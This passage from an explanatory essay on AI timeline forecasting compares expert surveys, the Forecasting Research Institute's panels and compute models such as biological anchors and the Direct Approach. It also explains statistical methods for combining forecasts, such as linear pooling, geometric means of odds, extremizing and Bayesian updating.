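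When he gave tasks and occupations equal weight and used medians instead of means, the 50% date became 2073. The same 2023 survey can therefore support any of these dates:

| How the answers are used | 50% date |
|---|---|
| Tasks, only people who filled in years | 2040 |
| Tasks, both groups equally (the usual headline) | 2047 |
| Tasks, only people who filled in probabilities | 2057 |
| Tasks and occupations equally, using medians | 2073 |
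| Occupations, both groups equally | 2116 |

The 2073 date is probably the fairest single summary if the two questions describe the same event. If respondents understood them differently, the date mixes forecasts of different things, and no particular milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by then. Adamczewski is only moderately confident that merging the questions is an improvement. He prefers a range to a single date and suggests a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range doesn't show how much individuals disagreed, since the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048.

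### Asking the same people repeatedly

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose AGI forecast appeared at the start, deals with one of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in June 2025 and plans to run it for three years. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), describes monthly surveys of experts and members of the public about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects.

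At launch, the panel had more than 300 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people working in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists explain their numerical forecasts in writing. The expert group is much smaller than the one Grace and colleagues surveyed, and the institute chose its members for their standing in their fields instead of inviting everyone who had published. Profession seems to make little difference to the answers. In the first three waves, the four kinds of expert differed significantly in only about 8% of comparisons, when chance alone would produce about 5%.

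The institute wants forecasts that it can later check, but "rapid AI progress" is vague and hard to check, so it asked panellists to predict what the panel itself would conclude. One early question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prizewinning novels, outperform any human software engineer and do years of research in days or weeks. Panellists predicted what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario.

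The first report originally presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) objected that the question forced people to choose between three scenarios, so someone could vote for the rapid one because it was the closest, even if much of what it described had not happened. The more basic problem, raised in the discussion that followed, is that a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

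Two experts can give the same best estimate of the rapid scenario's vote share while holding different beliefs about AI progress, so the answers alone don't show what each expert believes. One expert might think there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that every panellist will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. Another might be certain that progress will be moderate, but expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway. Both would answer 23%, even though the second expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

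The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The number is unchanged, but it isn't a probability of rapid progress, so forecasters can't use it as one in a combined forecast.

### When will the panel agree that AGI exists?

LEAP's eighth wave, from April and May 2026, avoids this mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. The answers are ordinary probabilities because this event will either happen by then or not. They then gave the year they expected it to happen, if it does.

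Agreement could still come after AGI, or before it if the panel is easily impressed. The milestone is also somewhat uncertain, because the institute's detailed definition sets the bar at the 90th percentile of professionals, while a footnote in the same post describes AI that beats the top human performance on most non-physical work. Panellists presumably used the detailed definition, but any who used the footnote's were forecasting something closer to the AI Futures Project's TED-AI.

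The median date of 2050 assumes that the panel will agree before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the overall arrival curve:

| By | If it happens before 2100 | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall curve rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100 and, conditional on that, a median of 2047, so their forecast implies about a 40% chance by 2047.

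Multiplying medians like this is a shortcut, and its accuracy depends on which people give which answers. For example, three people might give AGI a 100%, 80% and 40% chance of arriving this century. The conditional dates they give are 2035, 2050 and 2080, which correspond to conditional probabilities of 80%, 50% and 10% for AGI by 2050. If the most confident person gives the earliest date and the least confident gives the latest, their overall probabilities for 2050 are 80%, 40% and 4%. The median is 40%, which equals the product of the two medians (80% × 50%).

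The same dates could belong to different people. The person who is certain of AGI might expect it in 2080, the one who gives it 80% in 2035, and the one who gives it 40% in 2050. Their overall probabilities for 2050 would then be 10%, 64% and 20%, so the median would be only 20%, even though neither the median probability nor the median date has changed. To get the exact answer, the institute would have to multiply each panellist's two numbers before taking the median. The shortcut is probably not far off in practice, since people who doubt that AGI will come this century most likely also expect it late, but the overall median could easily be wrong by a few years.

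The Forecasting Research Institute has since reused this two-part format, which is easy to misread. In its ninth wave, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, the experts gave a 50% chance that it will come by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an overall chance of about 31% by 2035. The ninth wave was about risks and the tenth, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about benefits, so the eighth is still the one to use for AGI dates.

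Another question in the eighth wave is closer to the usual definition of TAI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how large AI's impact will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and Level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. In the first wave, the institute also gave the industrial revolution as an example of Level 9. On average, experts now give AI a 24% chance of reaching Level 9 and an 11% chance of reaching Level 10, which is comparable to the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 will be at least as large as the industrial revolution's.

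This was the first question the institute had repeated, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered it both times. Over nine months, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Because the respondents were the same, a change of sample can't explain the rise, whereas it could explain differences between the rounds that Grace and colleagues compared. The AGI question has no earlier answer to compare with 2050.

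The 35% is also well above the roughly 20% chance that the panel will agree by 2039 that AGI exists. Part of the difference may be statistical, since the 35% is a mean, which a confident minority can pull up, while the 20% comes from medians. Many experts may also expect AI to transform society before it can outperform strong professionals at nearly all desk work, or at least before the panel agrees that it can.

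## What happens when forecasters supply the inputs to a compute model?

The most direct way to combine measurement and judgement is to let forecasters supply some of a compute model's inputs. They then only have to predict quantities such as the price of computing in 2030, which is closer to the questions on which good forecasters have a track record.

The Forecasting Research Institute put forecasts from its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) into two compute models, Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors and Epoch AI's Direct Approach. This moved both models' dates for transformative AI decades later, but their probabilities were still far higher than those the participants gave when asked about it directly.

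### The tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts worked on AI, nuclear war, biosecurity, climate change or existential risk in general. Over four stages, participants discussed their forecasts in teams and revised them, and each team wrote down its main arguments. The institute offered prizes for good arguments.

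Nobody can reward a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2070, so the institute used reciprocal scoring for long-run questions. This method rewards people for correctly predicting what other forecasters will answer. It gives participants a reason to think carefully, but perhaps also to stay near the consensus they expect.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. On one question about the date of advanced AI, the spread of the superforecasters' answers shrank by 38%, while the spread among the nine AI experts who answered grew by 35%.

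XPT participants forecast three quantities that resemble inputs to a compute model: the cost of the largest AI training run, the lowest price of computing power, and how much less compute an image classifier would need to match AlexNet, a system from 2012. The tournament had no question about how much compute TAI requires, so both models use their original estimates for that.

### Cotra's model with the forecasters' inputs

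Rose Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, compares the median superforecaster's answers with Cotra's:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Years for that cost to double | 2.5 | 8.4 |
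| Years for the compute requirement to halve | 2 to 3.5 | 1.6 |

Replacing Cotra's inputs with the superforecasters' lowers the chance that developers can afford enough compute for TAI from 46% to about 20% by 2050, and from 78% to 60% by 2100. The median date moves from about 2050 to about 2090. Hadshar also tried the ends of the superforecasters' ranges. The most favourable combination gave 32% by 2050 and the least favourable gave 7%. Experts' inputs gave similar results, except that their most favourable combination gave 51%, a little above Cotra's 46%.

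Growth in spending makes the most difference, followed by the fall in the price of compute. Cotra's figures imply that the largest training run in 2040 will cost $64 billion, whereas the superforecasters' figures imply about $130 million, roughly 500 times less. Cotra asked what a company could raise for a project that might transform the economy, and worked backwards from that amount. Many XPT forecasters instead multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. Their teams argued that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for years, that technology companies were cutting budgets, and that a shortage of text would keep models small.

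The $35 million forecast for 2024 was probably too low before the tournament ended, since Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 had cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. Even Cotra's inputs underestimated the growth of effective compute, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Part of the difference in the table comes from mismatched definitions and mistakes rather than disagreement. The XPT question was about the retail price of a chip, while Cotra allowed for large companies paying two or three times less. Cotra also counted improvements specific to machine learning that the question left out. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty price data, and some participants relied on an outdated Wikipedia article and predicted future prices above what chips already cost.

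The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra only about algorithmic efficiency. But their forecast was about image classification, where researchers can aim at a fixed target, and Cotra expected slower progress towards TAI. When Hadshar slowed the superforecasters' rate to allow for this, the results hardly changed.

### The Direct Approach with the forecasters' inputs

Hadshar (2023), in *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs*, repeated the exercise with Epoch AI's model. The ranges for Epoch AI are 80% intervals, and those for the forecasters are 90% intervals built from the group's median answers:

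| | Epoch AI's defaults | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain (orders of magnitude a year) | 0.21–0.65 | 0.09–0.20 | 0.15–0.23 |
| Cost of the largest run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Chance of TAI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
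| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

Spending growth again matters most, this time closely followed by algorithmic efficiency. The starting cost has very little effect. The same XPT efficiency forecast that moved the date earlier in Cotra's model moves it later in Epoch AI's, because Epoch AI assumed much faster progress than Cotra did.

The dates are approximate. The model draws its inputs at random, so Hadshar averaged five runs for each column. Three days after Hadshar's post, Epoch AI fixed a bug that had made the compute requirement far too low in a small share of simulations, so the dates in all three columns may be slightly too early.

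Epoch AI's defaults also depend on judgement. In October 2023 it decided to extrapolate spending from all significant training runs instead of only the largest, and it raised its estimate of algorithmic progress. The last published version of the *Direct Approach interactive model* has a median of 2029. Epoch AI says the model illustrates what a well-informed extrapolation would predict, and that its output is not the authors' overall view.

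The compute requirement, which stayed the same in all three columns, rests partly on a poll of Epoch AI's staff. Their 80% interval for the length of text that has to pass as human was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, and their median guess was that a human judge needs about 53 times as much text as an ideal one. So the version with XPT inputs combines two groups' opinions, and the smaller, untested group supplied the input that probably matters more. The research group Convergence Analysis tried other plausible values for these two estimates and found that these values could move the median a few decades later.

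The superforecasters' three growth rates in the first table add up to about 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. At that pace, a thousandfold error in the compute requirement moves the forecast date by about ten years, compared with 2.5 years in the faster of the earlier worked examples.

### What the forecasters said when asked directly

After the tournament, between November 2022 and February 2023, the institute surveyed the participants again. This time it asked for the probability of TAI by 2070, and separately for the probability of AGI. These are the median answers beside the results from the models:

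| Chance by 2070 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| TAI, from the Direct Approach with XPT inputs | 53% | 65% |
| AGI, asked directly | 13% | 25% |
| TAI, asked directly | 3.75% | 16% |

Cotra's model with the superforecasters' inputs gives about 35% by the same year, which is still nine times their direct answer.

Using the superforecasters' inputs lowered Epoch AI's forecast from 76% to 53%, which is still 49 percentage points above the superforecasters' direct answer. The inputs account for less than a third of the gap. For experts, they account for 11 of 60 points. Most of the disagreement must therefore come from something the three input questions didn't cover.

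Averaging the superforecasters' two numbers with equal weights gives a single forecast of 28%. Whether that average is meaningful depends on why the numbers are so far apart.

### Were they forecasting the same thing?

The survey defined the arrival of TAI as a year in which world economic output is more than 15% above its previous peak. The models instead give the date when developers can afford to train a system that *could* transform the economy. Cotra's definition involves faster growth, 20–30% a year according to Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, but her model doesn't test whether that growth happens.

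One can reasonably expect very capable AI and still doubt that the economy will grow that fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which is sympathetic to the idea, gives only about even odds of widespread automation followed by growth of 30% a year this century. Even assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey on AI's benefits gave a 10% chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050.

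The survey's AGI question matches the models better than the growth question does. It concerns cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Using it raises both groups' answers by about nine points, which closes roughly a fifth of the gap.

Another tournament question suggests that definitions matter much more than this. Participants forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the median superforecaster gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and about 75% by 2100. If the probability rises linearly between those years, it is about 42% in 2070, between the two models' results. Yet the superforecasters gave only a 2.75% chance that world economic growth would exceed 15% in any year by 2100.

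The 42% forecast is probably too high for TAI as defined in the models, because Bostrom might announce AGI well before AI can replace most workers. But 3.75% is almost certainly too low. The superforecasters' average of 28% mixes the chance that a technology can be built with the chance of an economic boom. Using the AGI answer, which is closer to the models' milestone, would raise that average to 33%.

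### Were they the same people?

The questions that supplied the model inputs were answered by 31 or 32 superforecasters, while 78 answered the later survey. Between 14 and 21 experts supplied inputs, including five to seven who specialised in AI, and 58 experts answered the survey's TAI question. The people who chose to forecast computing trends may have been more bullish about AI than the rest, which would partly explain the gap.

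Hadshar checked this by using only the inputs from people who also answered the survey. The Direct Approach then gives about 54% for superforecasters and 64% for experts, almost the same as before. But the direct answers used for comparison still come from everyone who took the survey, most of whom supplied no inputs.

The question about 15% growth helps a little here, because the institute asked it in both the tournament and the survey. The 34 superforecasters who answered it in the tournament and later took the survey gave 2.75%, and all 78 in the survey gave 3%. Those who answered an AI question in the tournament thus seem fairly typical of the superforecasters, at least on this subject. The corresponding figures for experts are 16.9% from ten people and 10% from 58, so their comparison is less reliable. The way to correct for a difference in who answered is to match each person's inputs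 with that person's direct answer before taking any median, since changing the weights in the average can't do this.

Unlike the tournament, the survey also offered no rewards and involved no teamwork, and ChatGPT came out while the survey was running. None of this is likely to explain the low answers. The superforecasters were just as sceptical about rapid growth in the tournament, where they had incentives, and ChatGPT should, if anything, have made people expect TAI sooner.

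### Did they hold consistent beliefs?

Some participants clearly gave inconsistent answers. The median expert gave TAI a 16% chance by 2070, but gave growth above 15% only a 10% chance by 2100. The survey used the same definition for both, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first, because it covers a longer period. If everyone had answered consistently, the medians would have been in that order too. The AI specialists were further off, with 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made people think of a more likely event than the definition described.

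The AGI forecasts have a similar problem. About 36% of experts gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2070, but 61% agreed or strongly agreed that it would arrive within 50 years (by the end of 2072). Among superforecasters, the figures were 26% and 38%. The two extra years can hardly explain these gaps.

The case for averaging is strongest if people have only a vague belief about TAI and each way of asking gives a noisy reading of it. The average of two readings may then be better than either, provided the errors are at least partly independent and not all in one direction. But the superforecasters' direct answers about growth were very stable, at around 3% each time, so random noise is unlikely to explain much of the gap between their direct answers and what their inputs imply. Showing people what their inputs imply and asking which of their answers they want to change would be more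 informative than averaging.

### Did they reject the models?

Hadshar thinks the forecasters very likely would not have accepted the Direct Approach's assumptions. The forecasters' written arguments support this. Some teams doubted that scaling laws would continue to hold, or expected the last steps towards AGI to need new breakthroughs. Others mentioned wars, economic downturns and deliberate slowdowns, which the models mostly leave out.

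It is possible to work out how strong this rejection would have to be. Suppose a superforecaster thinks that the Direct Approach with XPT inputs is right with probability *v*, and otherwise expects TAI by 2070 with probability *x*. The overall forecast is then

0.0375 = 0.53*v* + *x*(1 − *v*)

Since *x* can't be negative, *v* can be at most about 7%. With the 13% answer for AGI, the limit rises to about 25%. For experts, the limits are about 25% and 38%. This calculation simplifies by treating a group's medians as one person's beliefs, but it shows that the superforecasters would have to be very doubtful of the model, even with the better-matched question.

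The 53% combines the superforecasters' views on spending and efficiency with Epoch AI's views on everything else. If the gap exists mainly because the superforecasters reject the model, the 53% is not their forecast. Their direct answer already reflects how much they trust compute models, so averaging it with the 53% counts the model twice. An equal-weight average gives the model at least half the influence, while the superforecasters would apparently give it a quarter at most.

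That could still be the right choice for someone who trusts the model more than the forecasters did. But the forecasters' direct answer would then be the wrong number to combine with the model's result, because the calculation needs *x*, their probability of TAI if the model is wrong. The XPT didn't ask for that probability.

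## How are several forecasts combined into one?

The 28% in the previous section is the simple average of a model's 53% and the superforecasters' direct answer of 3.75%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead, also with equal weights, gives 17%. Combining forecasts therefore requires choosing a formula as well as weights. The right formula depends on whether the forecasts are rival models, people's overall judgements, or pieces of evidence.

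### Averaging probabilities, odds or dates

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, trace it back at least to a 1961 paper by Stone. If source 1 gives a milestone probability p₁ of arriving by some year and has weight w₁, and so on for the others, the pooled probability is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

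The geometric mean of odds multiplies odds instead of adding probabilities:

p/(1 − p) = [p₁/(1 − p₁)]^w₁ × [p₂/(1 − p₂)]^w₂ × …

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

It is also possible to average dates, which statisticians call averaging quantiles. If t₁(q) is the year when source 1's arrival curve reaches probability q, the pooled curve reaches q in the year

t(q) = w₁t₁(q) + w₂t₂(q) + …

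Suppose one source gives TAI a 1% chance by some year, another gives it 50%, and they have equal weights. The linear pool is 25.5%. The odds are 1:99 and 1:1, so their geometric mean is about 1:10, or a probability of 9%. If the first source gave 0.01% instead, the linear pool would still be 25%, but the geometric mean would fall to 1%. The choice of method hardly matters when sources roughly agree: for 20% and 40%, the linear pool is 30% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 29%. Compute models and surveys often disagree enough for the choice to matter a good deal.

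The same problem arises with whole curves. Suppose a model's forecast of the arrival date is a bell curve centred on 2035 with a standard deviation of 4 years, and a survey's is a bell curve centred on 2065 with a standard deviation of 12 years.

| | 10% date | Median date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 2030 | 2035 | 2040 |
| Survey | 2050 | 2065 | 2080 |
| Linear pool | 2032 | 2042 | 2075 |
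| Geometric mean of odds, year by year | 2036 | 2042 | 2047 |
| Average of dates | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |

The linear pool has two humps, one around each source's date, with very little probability between them. Most of its spread comes from the disagreement between the sources. Averaging the dates instead gives a single hump around 2050, a date that is unlikely under both sources. Averaging dates makes sense if the sources are noisy estimates of the same date and their errors partly cancel, but it makes much less sense if either the model or the survey is basically right.

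*Is it better to average probabilities or quantiles?* (2013) compared the two methods on professional forecasts of American growth and inflation, and averaging quantiles did better. But economists forecasting next year's inflation rarely disagree the way these two curves do. Averaging quantiles, which here are dates, also requires every source to have a date for every probability. A panel that gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, but makes no forecast for later years, has no 90% date to average.

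The geometric mean gives the strangest result in the table. It puts 80% of the probability between 2036 and 2047, where the model puts about 40% and the survey 6%. The model assigns almost 100% probability to TAI arriving by the late 2040s, and probabilities that high correspond to very large odds, which raise the mean sharply. If the model's bell curve is too narrow, as it probably would be in practice, much of that overconfidence carries over to the pooled curve.

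### Rival models and people's judgements

The best argument for the linear pool applies to models whose assumptions can't all be true. If exactly one of them holds, the probability of TAI by a given year is

P(TAI) = P(model 1 holds) × P(TAI if model 1 holds) + P(model 2 holds) × P(TAI if model 2 holds) + …

This is a linear pool in which each weight is the forecaster's credence in a model. Epoch AI justified a linear pool this way for the models in its review of timelines, but combined the judgement-based forecasts by taking the geometric mean of their odds.

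Real timeline models don't fit the argument perfectly, because they can overlap. Cotra's biological anchors and the Direct Approach project spending and efficiency in similar ways, so both could be roughly right, or both wrong for the same reason. The list of models also has to be complete. A forecaster who puts only 60% of the weight on compute models has to give the other 40% to "something else" and say when TAI would arrive in that case. The equation for the superforecasters' doubts in the previous section was a pool of this kind, with weight *v* on the Direct Approach and the rest on everything else.

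If the weights are credences, they should change when evidence comes in. Bayesian model averaging multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to what happened, then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two equally weighted models assigned an event probabilities of 60% and 20%, and the event happened, their new weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. Wang and colleagues point out the drawback that, with enough data, nearly all the weight goes to a single model, even if every model on the list is wrong.

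A person's overall judgement, unlike a single model's forecast, already allows for the chance that any particular model is wrong. Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default for combining such judgements in *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* (2021). He says it beat both the average probability and the median in the two large tests he knew of, and he likes that it makes a group update on evidence as one rational person would.

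Suppose the two forecasters at 1% and 50% see news that is three times as likely if TAI is coming by the date in question as if it isn't. Both multiply their odds by three, which takes them to 2.9% and 75%. The geometric mean of odds goes from 9% to 23%, whether we pool before the news or after. The order does matter with the linear pool, because averaging the new probabilities gives 39%, while updating the old average of 25.5% gives 51%. The two orders agree only if we also raise the weight of the forecaster at 50% to 0.66, because that forecaster had given the news a higher probability. Bayesian model averaging makes this adjustment, which is natural when the weights are credences in models but less so when they reflect how much we respect two people.

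The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues the opposite, mainly because averaging log odds can produce probabilities that don't sum to 100%. Suppose three experts each divide the future into "before 2040", "2040 to 2070" and "later or never". Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Averaging their log odds gives every period 32.5%, for a total of 97.5%. Rescaling fixes the total, but then the probability of one period depends on how we divided up the others. The same problem affects the curves in the table. Pooling the odds of arrival by each year gives a median of 2042, while pooling the probability densities geometrically and rescaling gives 2038.

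Extreme answers are also a practical problem, because a single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever the other answers are. Some AI researchers answer "never" in surveys, so anyone using this method on the raw answers has to trim those answers first or use the median instead.

The linear pool seems safer for combining a compute model with a survey, because the two may well rest on incompatible assumptions about how AI will develop, and linear pooling keeps one overconfident forecast from dominating the result. The geometric mean is better suited to combining individual forecasts within a panel, provided nobody's answers are absurd.

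### Should the pooled probability be more extreme?

Groups of forecasters are often too cautious when we average them. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, correct for this by extremizing, which means pushing the pooled probability *p* away from 50%:

extremized p = pᵃ / [pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ]

This multiplies the log odds by *a*. With *a* = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%.

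One of their reasons is that random error is lopsided near the ends of the scale. Someone who should say 99% can be too high by at most one point but too low by many, so errors pull the average towards the middle. The median avoids this problem. Their other reason, which also applies to the median, is that sensible people hedge because they know they are missing information, but the group may have most of it between them. If ten people say 60% for ten different reasons, someone who knew all ten should be much more confident than 60%.

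How far to push the average forecast, and in which direction, depends on where the forecasters started. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives an example in which two experts start at 50%, see independent evidence, and both end up at 25%. Each has found evidence of 3 to 1 against, so together they have 9 to 1 against, and the right answer is 10%. If they had both started at 10% and moved up to 25%, the right answer would be 50%. The push should therefore be away from the starting probability, or base rate. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) makes the same point about rain. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the combined forecast should be higher than 30%.

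Extremizing is only justified to the extent that people know different things. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, derive the weights for *k* interchangeable experts whose information has correlation ρ. On a suitably transformed probability scale, the experts' combined weight is

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

and the starting probability gets whatever brings the total to one. Two experts with uncorrelated information get a combined weight of 2, and the starting probability gets −1, because a plain average would count it twice. If the correlation is 0.75, the experts' weight falls to 1.14. Even a hundred such experts get only 1.33. If everyone knows exactly the same things, the weight is 1 and there is no reason to extremize. Lichtendahl and colleagues also find cases where shared information justifies moving the average back towards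 the starting probability.

Two papers offer some support for extremizing by default. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) shows that, under its model, extremizing slightly is more likely to help than to harm. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) look for the extremizing factor with the best worst-case guarantee, assuming that each extra forecast adds less information than the one before. This factor approaches √3, or about 1.73, as the number of experts grows.

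For TAI, though, nobody knows the base rate. Suppose a panel's pooled probability for 2050 is 40%, and we extremize it by multiplying its distance from an assumed base rate, measured in log odds, by 1.73. (This is a loose use of the factor, which Neyman and Roughgarden derived for averages of ordinary quantities.) The result is 33% if we assume a base rate of 50%, but 71% if we assume 10%. Sevilla suggests extremizing when a group's past pooled forecasts have been underconfident, but no group has such a record for the arrival of TAI. It is probably best not to extremize here.

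### Treating a survey as evidence

Instead of averaging a survey with a model, a forecaster can start with the model and ask what the survey reveals about whether it is right. Lichtendahl and colleagues quote a line from Morris, who developed this approach in 1974: "to the decision maker, the probability assessment is information." By Bayes' rule,

new odds = model's odds × P(survey answer if TAI arrives by then) / P(survey answer if it doesn't)

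In the example from the first section, a model gives a milestone a 70% chance by 2035 and a survey gives it 20%. Suppose experts would give an answer that low 60% of the time if the milestone weren't coming by 2035, and 30% if it were. The model's odds then fall from 70:30 to 21:18, a 54% chance. If experts tend not to foresee such milestones, they might give the low answer 50% of the time even when the milestone is coming by 2035, which makes the result 66%. An equal-weight linear pool would give 45% in both cases.

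Unlike an average, the result also doesn't have to lie between the two forecasts. Suppose the model's builders and the experts all started at 10% and had completely independent information. The experts' 20% would then be evidence for early arrival, since they moved up from 10%, and the combined probability would be 84%.

Bayes' rule seems the right way to think about the problem, but it is hard to use. According to Wang and colleagues, the main difficulty is the likelihood, which has to reflect the experts' bias and precision and how much their information overlaps with the other evidence. The 30% and 60% above are invented, and we have no past arrivals of TAI from which to measure them. Using the rule does at least require a forecaster to state how surprising the survey would be if the model were right, which choosing a weight of 0.5 does not.

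### Experts have already seen the trends

Experts' answers already draw partly on compute trends, so this blend clearly violates the assumption of independent information. Epoch AI treats models as roughly a prior and people's judgements as a posterior that may already include the models, so averaging the two counts the trends twice. If experts' answers depend 60% on compute trends and a forecaster weights the model and the survey equally, the trends get 80% of the influence.

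How much this should change the weights depends on the sources' errors. Wang and colleagues describe how Bates and Granger, in 1969, worked out the weights that minimize the variance of the combined error, assuming unbiased forecasts. For two dates whose errors have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and correlation ρ, the best weight on source 1 is

w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

Suppose the model is typically off by 10 years and the survey by 15. If their errors are independent, the model should get a weight of 0.69 and the survey 0.31. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the survey's weight falls to 0.14, and at a correlation of about 0.67 it reaches zero because the survey adds nothing useful. If the survey is more accurate, it is the model's weight that falls as the correlation rises. The model adds nothing if the experts have already taken sensible account of the compute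 trends.

Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Epoch AI could not tell whether the forecasters it reviewed rejected the models or accepted them with different inputs. A survey could help by asking people for their forecasts before and after showing them the model's result, to see how much of it they had already taken into account.

### Matching the milestones first

Before pooling forecasts of different milestones, the forecaster has to translate them into forecasts of a single one.

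Suppose a compute model gives a 30% chance that AI capable of transforming the economy will exist by 2035, 60% by 2045 and 65% by 2050, while a survey asks about the transformation itself. If the delay between the two is equally likely to be 5 or 15 years, the model's chance of a transformation by 2050 is the average of its figures for 2045 and 2035, or 45%. The 45% is the figure to pool with the survey's answer for 2050, because pooling the 65% would assume there is no delay. The length of the delay is still a guess.

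Forecasts of different milestones can sometimes be compared when one milestone is at least as hard as the other. HLMI includes physical work, so it should arrive no earlier than AI that only has to do desk work. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047, which implies at least a 50% chance of desk-work AI by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave AGI, its desk-work milestone, roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The gap between the two surveys is therefore wider than their dates suggest, although the panel also had to allow for cost and for how long its members would take to agree.

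### Why equal weights are hard to beat

Forecasters in other fields have repeatedly found that weights estimated from past errors do no better than a plain average, and often do worse, even though in theory more accurate sources should get more weight. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle, and Wang and colleagues give many examples. In the M4 competition, which tested methods on 100,000 data series, a simple equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series. A study of growth and unemployment forecasts found few weighting schemes that beat the simple average.

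The usual explanation is that the best weights are hard to estimate and improve the forecast only slightly. In the example with errors of 10 and 15 years, if the errors are again independent, the ideal weights are 0.69 on the model and 0.31 on the survey. They give a typical error of 8.3 years, about eight months less than the 9.0 years from equal weights. Only weights on the model between 0.5 and 0.88 do better than equal weights. Someone who misjudged the sources and gave the model a weight of 0.3 would have a typical error of 10.9 years, compared with 10 years for the model alone. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes work by Smith and Wallis showing that estimated weights are often further from the ideal than equal weights are.

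*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) offers a rival explanation. It finds that uncertainty in the forecasting models themselves can easily be much larger than the effect of changing the weights, so a test can tell two sets of weights apart only if they are very different. On this view, equal weights may not be especially good, and the data are too noisy to show that other weights are better.

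Wang and colleagues recommend simple averages when there is little past data or when the process may be changing, and both are true of TAI. But the evidence for this comes from quantities that people forecast repeatedly, usually with sources much more alike than a compute model and a survey. The evidence is a good reason to distrust finely tuned weights, but a weaker reason to give equal weight to a source that looks clearly worse.

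Simple weighting rules that need no estimation can still help. Sevilla reports that the choice of weights seems to matter much more than the choice of pooling formula, and that giving more weight to recent forecasts or to people with better track records has worked well in some cases. Weighting by recency would favour the 2026 panel over the 2023 survey.

Equal weighting also depends on what we count as a source. A forecaster who collects five compute models and one survey, and weights all six equally, unintentionally gives compute five-sixths of the total weight. Wang and colleagues review some methods that group similar forecasts, average within each group, and then combine the groups. Weighting the groups equally here would give the five compute models half the total weight and the survey the other half.

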